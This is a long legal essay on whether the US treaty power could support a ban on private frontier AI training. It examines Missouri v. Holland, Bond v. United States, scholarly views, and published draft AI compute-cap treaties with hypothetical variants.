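# Whether the US treaty power reaches a ban on private frontier AI development

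## The constitutional question and four model treaties

The treaty power allows the President to make treaties with other nations if two thirds of the Senators present consent. The clause of the Constitution that grants this power does not list permitted topics. The omission causes no trouble for most treaties, because they cover ordinary subjects such as peace, trade, borders and extradition, and nobody doubts that the United States may make agreements about these.

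It could be harder to tell whether a treaty on artificial intelligence concerns foreign or domestic affairs. Suppose the United States signs a treaty that bars American companies from training AI models above a set size. (Training is the long computation that produces a model.) A company in Texas that planned such a run on its own chips, in its own building, for American customers would have to give it up. On one view, the Constitution's treaty power covers the ban because the United States has made an agreement with other nations about a technology that endangers all of them, which is the sort of thing treaties are for. On the other view, the power does not cover it, because the federal government is regulating a domestic industry and the agreement of other nations does not make that a matter of foreign affairs.

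American lawyers have argued since the 1790s over whether treaties have a subject-matter limit, meaning a rule that bars US treaties on some topics, whatever a treaty's terms. The modern argument is mostly about two Supreme Court cases, Missouri v. Holland (1920), on migratory birds, and Bond v. United States (2014), on a chemical weapons treaty. No published work seems to apply that argument to AI, so neither courts nor scholars have examined the application attempted here.

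### The clauses

The Treaty Clause is in Article II, section 2. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause* (2025), the law professor Michael Ramsey points out that it has no express limits on its scope, unlike the clauses that give Congress its power to make laws. The framers also deliberately gave the House of Representatives no role in approving treaties. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, James Wilson of Pennsylvania moved to require the House's approval as well as the Senate's, and his motion lost ten states to one.

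They chose the two-thirds vote as the safeguard instead. Ramsey traces it to a dispute in the 1780s, when the northern states favored a trade treaty with Spain that would have given up American demands on the Mississippi. The southern states were a minority in Congress, but they could block the treaty because it needed the support of nine of the thirteen states. An AI treaty would likewise need support from well beyond one party or region, but it could bind the United States without a vote in the House.

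The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, so they prevail over state law. Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*, a legal annotation, describes them as standing "on the same footing with acts of Congress". When a treaty and a federal statute conflict, American courts apply the later one. Congress could therefore undo the domestic effect of an AI treaty by passing a contrary statute, although the United States would still be bound by its obligations to its treaty partners.

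Courts apply a self-executing treaty directly as domestic law. Such a treaty ranks equal to a federal statute, above state law and below the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Other treaties bind the United States toward its partners, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a statute to implement them. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in Medellín v. Texas (2008), where the President had tried to make state courts give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice. He needed authority from Congress because the treaty behind the judgment was not self-executing. The Court described Congress as "up to the task of implementing non-self-executing treaties" (FindLaw).

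Congress may legislate only under the powers that the Constitution lists, called its enumerated powers. The most important of these for AI is the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. The Necessary and Proper Clause also lets Congress pass laws to carry out its listed powers and the other powers of the federal government, including the treaty power. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people all powers that the Constitution neither grants to the federal government nor denies to the states. The states therefore have a general power to legislate for the public good, called the police power, which the federal government lacks.

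The list of enumerated powers limits Congress, but the President and the Senate make treaties. *Federalism and the Treaty Power*, an essay on the legal site Law & Liberty, sets out both sides of the resulting problem. The power over interstate commerce belongs to "Congress", so the list does not limit what the President and the Senate may agree to with a foreign state. But it would be odd if the framers had restricted the rest of the federal government so carefully and then let the President and the Senate escape every restriction by making a treaty. The federal government, which has no general police power, could then acquire one through an agreement with any willing country.

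### Topic, statute, rights

A challenge to an AI treaty could raise any of three questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether the United States may make a treaty about private AI training at all. The second is whether Congress may pass the law that a valid treaty calls for, even if it could not have passed that law without the treaty. The third is whether a ban would violate individual rights, such as the freedom of speech. It might do so even if AI training is a proper topic for a treaty and Congress has the power to carry the treaty out.

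These questions can have different answers, and the result for the company in Texas depends on the combination. If the topic is proper but the treaty is not self-executing and Congress lacks the power to implement it, the United States owes its treaty partners a ban it cannot impose, and the company can keep training. If the treaty is void because of its topic but Congress's commerce power covers AI training, the company can still lose, provided Congress passes a statute that rests on the commerce power alone.

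Ramsey, in the Heritage Foundation essay, treats the treaty's topic and the implementing statute as separate open questions. On the statute, Missouri v. Holland and modern practice favor Congress. He cites a recent example, United States v. Rife (2022), in which a federal appeals court let Congress use a treaty to criminalize overseas conduct that its power over foreign commerce did not reach. Justice Scalia took the opposite view in Bond, arguing that a power to help *make* treaties ends once the treaty exists. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Trick or Treaty Power*, a reply from an advocacy group that had filed a brief in the case, answers that a nation can hardly make treaties if its partners doubt that it can carry them out. This concern seems especially serious for AI, since a rival would have little reason to stop its own training in return for a promise that no American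 court would enforce.

The objection based on individual rights is stronger than either of the others. The Supreme Court appears never to have held a treaty unconstitutional, according to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*, but it has said many times that treaties are subject to the Constitution. In Reid v. Covert (1957), Justice Black wrote for a plurality that the government could not use an international agreement to get around constitutional prohibitions. The legal scholar Duncan Hollis, in *An intersubjective treaty power*, describes the conventional wisdom that express prohibitions such as those in the Bill of Rights bind the treaty-makers, while attempts to derive limits on a treaty's topic from the general division of power between the states and the federal government have "fared less well".

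The rest of this discussion covers whether the treaty power reaches a ban on private frontier AI development. It includes the implementing statute where that changes the outcome and mostly leaves out individual rights, though they could well decide a real case.

Most international agreements that the United States makes today are not treaties in the constitutional sense. Presidents make some on their own authority, and Congress approves others by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. An AI agreement could take that second route, and its defenders would then naturally rely on Congress's own powers. The question of which subjects a treaty may cover arises on its own only when the President and two thirds of the Senate act under Article II, so every treaty considered below is an Article II treaty.

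### What the published drafts would ban

Advocates of a halt to AI development have already written treaty texts, some of them detailed. The fullest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) contains a complete draft with commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, with those two countries as its only initial members.

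The drafters limit the amount of computation used to train a model because nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training. They would have preferred to limit those abilities directly. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. These totals are written in scientific notation, so 1e24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

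Under Article IV of the draft, each party would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP, including its own and those of anyone within its jurisdiction. Models that existed before the agreement could stay in use, but nobody could put more than 1e23 FLOP of further training into them. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval, and runs below 1e22 would not. An American company planning a run of 5e23 FLOP, for example, would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it began, and the coalition's technical staff could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical staff could also grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but either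 country on the council could veto them.

Later articles support the cap by requiring that any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about \$500,000 in 2025, be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Private owners could keep their chips. Scher and colleagues chose that size with the training limits in mind. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 1e22 FLOP in about a week and 1e24 in about two years.

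Article VIII restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for training outside monitored facilities, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. If the coalition classifies such research as prohibited, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, is still allowed as long as it does not advance general abilities.

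Almost all of these duties fall on governments. A party "agrees to ban and prohibit" training, and for restricted research Article IX requires it to set penalties and pass any statutes needed to impose them. This wording looks non-self-executing, so in the United States the ban would probably reach a company only through an act of Congress, and the House would still get a vote. The drafters seem to expect this, since they cite as American precedents the statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and Congress's changes to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

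They also suggest that the government might bring chips into monitored sites by compulsory purchase, with the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. For the research restrictions, they point to the rule that treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but they concede that no one knows whether this rule is compatible with the First Amendment. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Article XIV raises another constitutional problem because it lets amendments take effect by consensus of the Executive Council, and it is not obvious how that fits with the Senate's right to consent to treaties.

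*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds but replaces the two superpowers with a new international agency that has a fifteen-member council. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law". Five council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the full membership elects the other ten by region. Runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP count as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can give notice that it needs longer. A constitutional test based on how much the parties really deal with one another might treat the two versions alike, but a test based on who controls an American laboratory might not.

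The idea of a compute cap is older than either text. Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also set the ban at 1e24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 1e21. The draft is shorter but harsher in one respect, because it prohibits the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap by both civilians and armed forces. Companies would therefore have had to withdraw models they were already selling. It also prohibits AI at or above human level, however little computation it takes, and commits the parties to negotiate over an international agency that would enforce the cap and do its own research on highly powerful AI.

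How much these caps would forbid depends on how much computation companies already use.

| Total FLOP | Rule or model | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | Regulation begins (2023 draft) | Miotti |
| 1e22 | Approval and monitoring begin (2025 draft) | Scher and colleagues |
| 1e23 | Ban on further training of existing models (2025 draft) | Scher and colleagues |
| 1e24 | Ban on new training (both drafts) | Scher and colleagues; Miotti |
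| 3e24 | DeepSeek-V3 | Scher and colleagues |
| 5e24 | gpt-oss-120B | Scher and colleagues |
| about 2e25 | GPT-4 | Public estimate |
| about 5e26 | Grok 4 | Public estimate |

The two figures at the bottom are outside estimates, since neither OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in 2023, nor xAI, which released Grok 4 in 2025, has published a total. If they are roughly right, GPT-4 used about 20 times the permitted amount of compute and Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues describe their cap as slightly below the scale of models near the state of the art in August 2025. That description fits DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained unusually efficiently, but understates the gap between the cap and the largest American runs. Scher and colleagues also count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 1e24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. A cap at this level would therefore stop a good deal of work some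 way behind the frontier, even though the banned activity is usually called frontier training, meaning the training of models at or near the highest capability.

No treaty of this kind is known to be in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Four model treaties

The published drafts combine several features that a court might weigh differently: powerful partners, mutual inspection, limits on huge projects, and limits on individual researchers. Varying these features one or two at a time makes it easier to see what a constitutional test does. The four model treaties below all stop the company in Texas from doing its planned run. They differ in what the other nations give, how far the ban extends, and how the treaty came about.

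The *reciprocal cap* is the simplest model. Its parties include the other leading AI states, most importantly China. They all bar everyone, including their own governments, from training above a threshold, and they accept inspection. The threshold can be 1e24 FLOP, though the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. In substance, this is the part of the MIRI draft that covers training runs and chips. It would be the easiest AI treaty to defend in court, because the United States gives up something of great value in return for the same sacrifice from its chief rival, and can verify compliance.

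Under the *exclusive project*, the parties ban private frontier training and allow only a joint international project to do it. Miotti's research agency resembles this model, and Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the rival plans they reject. Because the parties would continue the dangerous activity themselves, a critic could see the treaty as deciding whether public bodies or private firms may carry on a line of business inside the United States, which is a familiar kind of domestic economic policy. A defender would answer that no joint project can work while each government suspects that the other's companies are racing ahead of it.

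The *wide ban* extends to small training runs and to research on AI methods. It would apply to a university laboratory with a few dozen chips, or a graduate student who wants to publish a more efficient training algorithm. The MIRI draft falls between the wide ban and the reciprocal cap. Its Article VIII covers part of what the wide ban would, but the draft does not restrict training runs below 1e22 FLOP.

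The ban is this wide for a technical reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could match today's 1e24 FLOP model with about 1.2e22 FLOP, which 16 chips can supply in little more than a week. A fixed cap would then permit what it was meant to prevent, so the parties would have to lower it, stop the research that makes training more efficient, or both. The wide ban therefore has a real connection with the bargain between nations, but it also regulates extremely local conduct. A subject-matter limit has to account for both facts.

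The last model is the *nominal treaty*, a two-party treaty with a state that has no frontier developers. It provides for no inspection, and the President signs it after Congress has rejected the same ban. Nobody has proposed such a treaty. It is a deliberately awkward case, meant to isolate the worry about pretext, which is the use of the treaty power to obtain a domestic rule when dealing with another nation is not a real aim. The partner gives up nothing it had, and the United States learns nothing about anyone else's conduct, so the treaty's practical effect is to change the law within the United States.

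Even this treaty might not have that effect by itself. If its terms were not self-executing, the President would have to go back to Congress for an implementing statute, and a Congress that had just refused the ban could refuse it again. The case therefore matters in two situations. The President and the Senate might make the treaty self-executing, so that courts could order a company to stop without a vote in the House, though criminal penalties would, on the usual view, still need a statute. Or a later Congress might want the ban, doubt that its enumerated powers were sufficient, and rely on the treaty for the additional authority.

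## The broad view drawn from Missouri v. Holland

The broad view of the treaty power, which rests mainly on Missouri v. Holland, is that the United States may promise another nation almost anything the Constitution does not forbid, including a rule that Congress could not have enacted without a treaty. Although the case concerned migratory birds, it resembles the AI problem because the government sought a treaty when it feared that the courts would reject a purely domestic law.

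### The bird treaty

*Treaty-Making and the Nation* (David Golove, 2000), a long defense of the decision, describes how the treaty came about. Members of Congress first tried to regulate the hunting of migratory birds in 1904, when the birds were in danger of extinction. No state had much reason to restrain its own hunters, since hunters in the next state would shoot whatever they spared. The birds also mattered to farmers because they ate insects that damaged crops. But in Geer v. Connecticut (1896) the Supreme Court had ruled that each state held the wild game within its borders in trust for its citizens, which seemed to leave Congress nothing to regulate. Supporters of a federal law doubted its constitutionality enough that they also proposed a constitutional amendment. Congress passed the law in 1913 despite these doubts.

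Immediately after the Senate voted for the bird law, Senator Elihu Root of New York proposed a treaty with Canada, which he thought might give the government "constitutional authority to deal with this subject". As Secretary of State, he had argued during a quarrel with San Francisco over the segregation of Japanese schoolchildren that a treaty could override a city's school policy. Two federal district courts soon struck down the 1913 Act. The government appealed to the Supreme Court but delayed the argument, then dropped the appeal once it had a treaty and a new statute.

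The United States made the 1916 treaty with Great Britain, which still handled Canada's foreign relations. Both governments agreed to closed hunting seasons and promised to adopt the necessary laws or propose them to their legislatures. The Senate approved the treaty after thirty minutes of debate. Congress then passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, which made it illegal to kill, capture or sell the birds except as federal regulations allowed. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing it.

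All four federal district courts that heard challenges to the 1918 Act upheld it, including one whose judge had earlier struck down the 1913 Act. The Supreme Court also upheld it, by seven votes to two, and the dissenters wrote no opinion.

### Holmes's argument

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected Missouri's claim in *State of Missouri v. Ray P. Holland* (1920). He began with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves only powers not delegated to the federal government. Because the Constitution expressly delegates the treaty power, the amendment's text alone could not help Missouri. The state therefore also had to argue that a treaty cannot do what Congress could not do without one.

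Holmes treated the treaty power as separate from Congress's power to legislate without a treaty. He reasoned that under Article VI, a statute is supreme law only if Congress makes it in pursuance of the Constitution, whereas a treaty is supreme if the nation makes it "under the authority of the United States". Even if the lower courts had been right about the 1913 Act, their rulings did not settle whether the treaty was valid.

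Holmes thought it open to question whether "authority" meant anything more than following the formal steps for making a treaty, a remark that, taken alone, would leave the power without limits. But he denied that he meant "to imply that there are no qualifications to the treaty-making power". Any qualifications would have to come from somewhere other than the list of Congress's powers. Holmes did not explain where, though he observed that the bird treaty broke no express prohibition in the Constitution.

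Holmes next argued that the Constitution bars the states from making treaties, so if the federal government could not make one about birds, no American government could. He was unwilling to assume that the United States lacked a power that every civilized government must have. Holmes, who had been wounded three times in the Civil War, wrote that it had cost the framers' successors "much sweat and blood" to prove that they had created a nation. Many readers have taken this passage as a claim that the Constitution's meaning grows over time. Golove thinks Holmes was making a narrower point, that the war had defeated the old doctrine that some subjects were permanently closed to federal power. Missouri relied on that doctrine when it looked for a limit in what Holmes called "some invisible radiation" from the Tenth Amendment.

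Finally, Holmes answered Missouri's claim to own the birds by saying that nobody possesses a wild bird, and that these might be a thousand miles away in a week. The birds were a food supply and protected forests and crops. He argued that the United States could save them only by acting with another country, and that otherwise there might soon be none left.

It is unclear whether these facts were necessary to the result. If they were, a valid treaty might have to deal with something that crosses borders, which a data center in Texas does not. Holmes first mentioned the birds' migration when answering Missouri's claim to own them, which suggests it was only a reply to that claim. But he mentioned it again among his reasons for upholding the treaty, and Justice Thomas later based a narrower reading of Holland on it.

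Carlos Manuel Vázquez, in *Missouri v. Holland's Second Holding*, distinguishes two holdings in the case. The first is that treaties may cover matters outside Congress's enumerated powers, and the second is that Congress may then pass a statute to carry them out. Holmes spent nearly the whole opinion on the first and gave the second a single sentence, which critics have since attacked in particular. A self-executing treaty ban on AI training would need only the first holding. The MIRI draft leaves the ban to national legislation, so it would need both unless Congress's other powers were enough.

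### Holland in later cases

The Court soon applied Holland to much more ordinary matters. In Asakura v. City of Seattle (1924), a treaty with Japan conflicted with an ordinance that allowed only American citizens to work as pawnbrokers. The city complained that Holland had turned treaties into a substitute for legislation. A unanimous Court sided with a Japanese pawnbroker and said the treaty power reached "all proper subjects of negotiation between our government and other nations". In Santovincenzo v. Egan (1931), the Court relied on a treaty to award the property of an Italian who had died without known heirs to the Italian consul instead of the state of New York.

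Golove counts both decisions as reaffirmations of Holland. They do confirm that a state's usual control over a subject is no defense against a treaty. But both treaties protected foreigners living in the United States, a normal subject of diplomacy since the eighteenth century. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether any subjects are improper, though its reference to "proper subjects" suggests that some could be.

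In the 1950s Senator John Bricker of Ohio led a campaign to amend the Constitution. Under one version of his amendment, a treaty would have had domestic effect only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. Many supporters feared that human rights treaties would let Congress end racial segregation. A substitute fell one vote short in the Senate in 1954, but it mainly targeted agreements that presidents make without the Senate. In 1957 the plurality in Reid v. Covert said that treaties must comply with constitutional prohibitions, but it left Holland intact, with Justice Black writing that "the Tenth Amendment is no barrier" where the United States can validly make a treaty.

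The Court has cited Holland more recently in cases about Native American tribes. In United States v. Lara (2004), Justice Breyer cited it for the idea that a treaty can authorize Congress to deal with matters otherwise beyond its reach. Justice Barrett repeated this for the Court in Haaland v. Brackeen (2023), which upheld a federal law on the adoption and foster care of Native American children. These passages are weak authority for a new AI treaty, because neither case involved a new treaty with a foreign nation and Congress's broad power over Indian affairs had other sources. Haaland does show that the Court still cited Holland after Bond v. United States (2014), where the majority avoided deciding whether to limit it.

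### Whether any subject is excluded

People who accept Holland disagree about whether it leaves any subject outside the treaty power. The most permissive answer comes from the 1987 Third Restatement of foreign relations law, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Restatements summarize the law and do not bind courts, though judges often follow them. Comment c to section 302 rejects the requirement that treaties address matters of "international concern", a test that Charles Evans Hughes had proposed in 1929 and the Second Restatement had adopted. The drafters reasoned that the Constitution uses the word "treaty" in its international sense, and that the United States may therefore make agreements on almost any subject and for any motive, as international law allows.

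Critics take this to mean that a treaty need not concern international matters. Hollis, who believes the Constitution limits the subjects of treaties, says the Restatement is wrong. Golove thinks the critics have misread it. Under comment c, the United States may make agreements on subjects "suggested by" its national interests in relations with other nations, and an accompanying note excludes "a unilateral act dressed as an agreement". In his view, the drafters rejected only the idea of a fixed list of domestic topics that are of no concern to other countries.

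The wording gives Golove some support. But if only the President and the Senate decide what the national interest suggests, the phrase rules out very little. The critics' reading is therefore worth keeping as the widest version of the broad view, whether or not the drafters intended it.

Golove's own version is narrower. He denies that the states' reserved powers limit the subjects of treaties, but he accepts that a treaty must deal with a matter proper for negotiation and agreement among nations, a general limit that courts and commentators have recognized since the early republic. He interprets this limit as a test of purpose. A treaty must advance American interests in dealings with other nations, and it is void if its only purpose is to give Americans a domestic law that the President and the Senate favor.

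Golove explains the test with an example adapted from Louis Henkin, the Third Restatement's chief reporter. In it, the United States and Canada agree to adopt the same divorce code, though neither cares how the other's citizens divorce. Golove would hold the treaty unconstitutional even if Canada adopted the code. He would uphold it if Canada cared about American divorce law and the United States gained good relations or some other benefit by agreeing. Identical promises are therefore not enough to make a treaty constitutional. They aren't always required either, since the United States might make a binding promise in return for something informal, such as military cooperation.

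Holland does not settle which version is right. Missouri argued only that the states' reserved powers limited the treaty, so Holmes did not need to decide whether a treaty could be invalid because its subject was purely domestic. On the critics' reading, the Third Restatement's position goes beyond what the Court decided.

The American Law Institute has since begun a fourth edition. Its 2018 volume covers selected topics in treaties, jurisdiction and sovereign immunity, and the remaining topics are still in progress, according to the Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States*. The reporters named in *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States (Phase II)* (2026) include Curtis Bradley, the best-known academic critic of Holland, and Oona Hathaway, who has written on the treaty power's history and limits. The Institute's *Proposed Overall Table of Contents* (2024) begins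 with a chapter on the separation of powers and federalism, and Bradley and Hathaway may have to agree on its wording.

### Why the power might be so broad

The argument for the broad view starts from the fact that the Treaty Clause doesn't list the subjects a treaty may cover. The framers could have named the permitted kinds of treaty, such as peace, alliance and commerce, or allowed treaties only on subjects within Congress's powers, but they did neither. This is good evidence against limiting treaties to subjects within Congress's powers, but weaker evidence against a limit contained in the word "treaty", since the framers had no need to write down what everyone already understood the word to mean.

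The framers had also seen a limit of the kind that Missouri wanted. Article IX of the Articles of Confederation, the country's constitution until 1789, barred commercial treaties that would stop a state from charging foreigners the same duties as its own people or from banning imports and exports. The framers left this restriction out of the new Constitution. An opponent can answer that the restriction had lost its purpose, because the new Constitution gave Congress power over foreign commerce and took most import duties away from the states. On this reading, the omission shows only that the framers wanted national control of trade, not that they wanted a treaty power over every subject.

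Another reason to read the treaty power broadly is that nobody can predict what nations will need to negotiate about. James Madison told the Virginia ratifying convention in 1788 that he did not think it possible to list every case in which a treaty would be needed. No list written then would have included the number of arithmetic steps in a computation. But in the same speech Madison described the object of treaties as external, so he can't have thought every subject was suitable for a treaty.

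Golove's most useful point for AI is a distinction between what a government wants from a treaty and what it promises in return. The government cannot control what the other nation will ask for. Suppose China would stop its largest training runs only if the United States stopped its own. If the states' reserved powers put that subject outside the treaty power, American negotiators would have to refuse, however badly the country needed China's promise. The states could hardly make such an agreement themselves. They may make compacts with foreign governments if Congress consents, but the few they have made deal with matters such as a bridge over the Niagara River and fighting forest fires.

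Defenders also rely on political safeguards. The President needs a willing foreign government as well as a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Golove argues that the framers trusted the Senate to protect the states because they saw no practical way to draw a legal line. Hathaway and six co-authors also emphasize the political and diplomatic checks on abuse in a 2013 article that traces the dispute from the founding through Holland (announced in International Law Reporter's *Hathaway et al.: The Treaty Power*, 2012). The historical record offers some support. For years after Holland, American diplomats still cited constitutional difficulties when declining to join labor treaties, though Golove thinks they really feared the Senate.

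These checks explain why the framers might have accepted a broad power, but they do not show that it is unlimited. Political support does not create constitutional authority, and even a unanimous Congress cannot legislate beyond its enumerated powers. The Senate has also changed, with voters rather than state legislatures choosing its members since 1913.

### Bradley's objection and the treaty with Latvia

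The main objection to the broad view is that it gives the federal government a police power. Curtis Bradley argues in *The treaty power and American federalism* (1998) that the view drops two limits, either of which would largely protect the states. One would let treaties override the states' reserved powers only on truly international subjects, which would leave the states in control of most of their affairs. The other would let treaties cover any subject but keep them within Congress's enumerated powers. Without either limit, the President and the Senate can make supreme federal law on any subject, so long as another country agrees.

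Bradley thinks this danger has grown. Treaties once dealt mainly with matters such as diplomatic immunity, neutrality and trade barriers, but since the Second World War nations have also made treaties about how governments treat their own citizens, and these can cover almost anything a state regulates. He doubts that limiting the subjects of treaties is workable. He would instead apply to treaties the same federalism limits that apply to Congress's statutes, and overrule Holland as far as necessary. Under his rule, a treaty could still ban frontier AI training if Congress could ban it under its commerce power. The dispute matters only inside the fifty states, because Congress's power over the territories and the District of Columbia is not limited to listed subjects, as *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution* (2015) points out.

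Justice Scalia gave the objection its best-known example in his opinion in Bond. In United States v. Lopez (1995), the Court had struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun near a school was not interstate commerce. Scalia suggested that the government could escape that ruling by signing a treaty with Latvia in which each country promised to keep guns away from its schools. Congress could then pass the same ban to carry out the treaty. Scalia was attacking Holland's holding about statutes, but the example also works against its holding about treaties, since the President and the Senate could try to make the ban self-executing. The example has the same structure as the nominal treaty on AI.

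Under Golove's test, the Latvian treaty is void unless the United States has a real interest in Latvian schools or Latvia is giving something else in return. The widest version of the broad view provides no such ground for voiding it. Its defenders can only reply that presidents do not use treaties this way and rarely have reason to. After Lopez, for example, Congress restored the ban without a treaty by limiting it to guns that had moved in or affected interstate commerce.

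Golove also objects to Bradley's proposal to confine treaties to the enumerated powers of Congress. Courts and commentators have long accepted that a treaty must deal with a proper subject of negotiation, but Bradley's limit has much less historical support. If the first limit has grown weak, lawyers cannot replace it with Bradley's and claim the same historical support.

He also disputes the history of modern treaties. Kansas's brief in Holland warned that a ruling for the government would allow treaties on child labor, the minimum wage, marriage and divorce. Two years earlier the Court had struck down a federal child labor law, and the new International Labor Organization had just held its first conference in Washington. The justices therefore had good reason to know how far their ruling might extend. The bird treaty itself restricted what Americans could do in their own country, so an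 AI treaty that binds American companies at home would not be new in that respect.

Bradley's strongest remaining point is that judges may not enforce a limit based on a treaty's purpose. Golove leaves open whether they would, and he acknowledges that they are reluctant to question the motives of the President and the Senate in foreign affairs. The bird treaty is an awkward precedent for him. Root had openly recommended it as a way around a constitutional problem at home, and Golove himself writes that if the government could ever be accused of bad faith in making a treaty, it was then. The Court did not discuss the possibility. The treaty might have survived an inquiry into its purpose, because American and Canadian hunters were shooting the same birds and each country needed the other to limit the hunting. But a limit that judges never enforce would do little to protect the company in Texas.

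### The four model treaties on the broad view

Both versions of the broad view would uphold the reciprocal cap, since the US clearly accepts limits at home in exchange for other countries' promises. If AI built in one country endangers people in others, the facts also resemble those of Holland, because no country could protect itself alone.

The exclusive project also passes Golove's test, which permits closing American laboratories if that is part of what the United States gives in exchange for the joint project and the other parties' promise to close theirs. The project would fail only if the President and the Senate wanted public control of AI for its own sake and used the project as a pretext.

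The wide ban is harder to defend politically than legally. Neither version of the broad view sets a point at which conduct becomes too local for a treaty, so a treaty could reach a graduate student with a few chips much as it could reach a single hunter in a Missouri marsh. The student's better argument would be that a ban on publishing research violates the First Amendment. Golove recognizes one limit that could affect the drafting. A treaty may regulate particular matters that normally belong to the states, but it may not permanently transfer lawmaking power over a whole subject from the states to Congress. On this reasoning, a treaty could ban specified training methods but could not give Congress authority over all future uses of computers.

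The two versions differ only on the nominal treaty. On the critics' reading of the Third Restatement, the treaty is valid because another nation has agreed to it and its subject does not matter. But it may be invalid even under the Restatement if the note about unilateral acts disguised as agreements has any force. Golove would hold the treaty void if its sole purpose was to obtain the ban that Congress had refused. The government could reply that the partner's promise would stop American companies from moving their training there. That is a real foreign interest, but it is hard to take seriously when the treaty provides for no inspection. A judge who examined motives no more closely than Holmes did might accept the reply.

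## The limits proposed by Justices Thomas and Alito in Bond

Golove's test requires judges to ask why the President and the Senate made a treaty. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), three Supreme Court Justices instead proposed limiting the subjects a treaty can address. The facts of the case had almost nothing to do with foreign affairs. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, pregnant. Bond stole an arsenic compound from the chemical manufacturer where she worked and ordered potassium dichromate, which photographers use in printing, from Amazon. Over the next several months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. Both chemicals can kill in high doses, but they are easy to see, so Haynes avoided them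 every time but one, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

The local police did nothing about Haynes's calls, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond stealing her mail. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon, under the statute Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bond pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison. She argued on appeal that Congress had no power to punish such a local crime.

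The government had told the trial court that it was not relying on Congress's commerce power, so the chemical weapons charges depended on the treaty. Swaine, in *Bond's breaches*, compares the case to a law school exam question whose absurd facts isolate an issue that seldom comes up alone. He thinks it was a poor vehicle for deciding anything, because the concession made it impossible to tell how much the treaty had added to what Congress could do without it. The government would be very unlikely to make the same concession in defending a ban on AI training.

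### The votes and their weight

All nine Justices sided with Bond in *Bond v. United States*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six, decided the case without ruling on the treaty power. He held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover purely local crimes. He also doubted that the Convention covered them, since he saw no reason to think the countries that ratified it "were interested in anything like Bond's common law assault".

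Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the statute plainly covered Bond, so they had to address the constitutional question. Scalia, joined by Thomas, argued that a treaty cannot enlarge Congress's power to legislate. Thomas wrote separately about which subjects treaties may address. Scalia joined all of that opinion, and Alito joined the three numbered parts that set out the history and the precedents. Alito also wrote a short opinion of his own.

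None of these opinions is binding law, because six Justices decided the case on another ground, which lower courts must follow. Thomas said he was only highlighting some of the evidence, since neither side had disputed the Convention's validity. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counts only three Justices who would have recognized limits on the treaty power that courts can enforce. The other six did not reject such limits, though, and the government's lawyer conceded at oral argument that "there may well be a line to be drawn" around the proper subjects of treaties.

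The opinions still surprised court watchers. According to Hollis, they had asked almost exclusively whether Missouri v. Holland would survive, and had barely discussed whether treaties must be about something international. All three concurring Justices accepted some version of that requirement.

Thomas predicted that the Court would get a chance to settle the matter "soon enough", but it does not appear to have taken such a case since. Scalia died in 2016. Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, who were in the majority, have also left the Court. The four who replaced them (Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson) do not appear to have written opinions on which subjects a treaty with a foreign nation may cover. A company that challenged an AI treaty on Thomas's theory would therefore need five votes for an argument that won three in 2014.

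### Thomas's history

Thomas worried, as Bradley does, that an unlimited treaty power would amount to a federal police power. He thought self-executing treaties especially dangerous because the House of Representatives has no part in making them. He looked for the limit in what people at the founding understood a treaty to be, and concluded that the President and the Senate may use the power to "arrange intercourse with other nations, but not to regulate purely domestic affairs". Intercourse here means dealings between nations, including those that involve their people and property.

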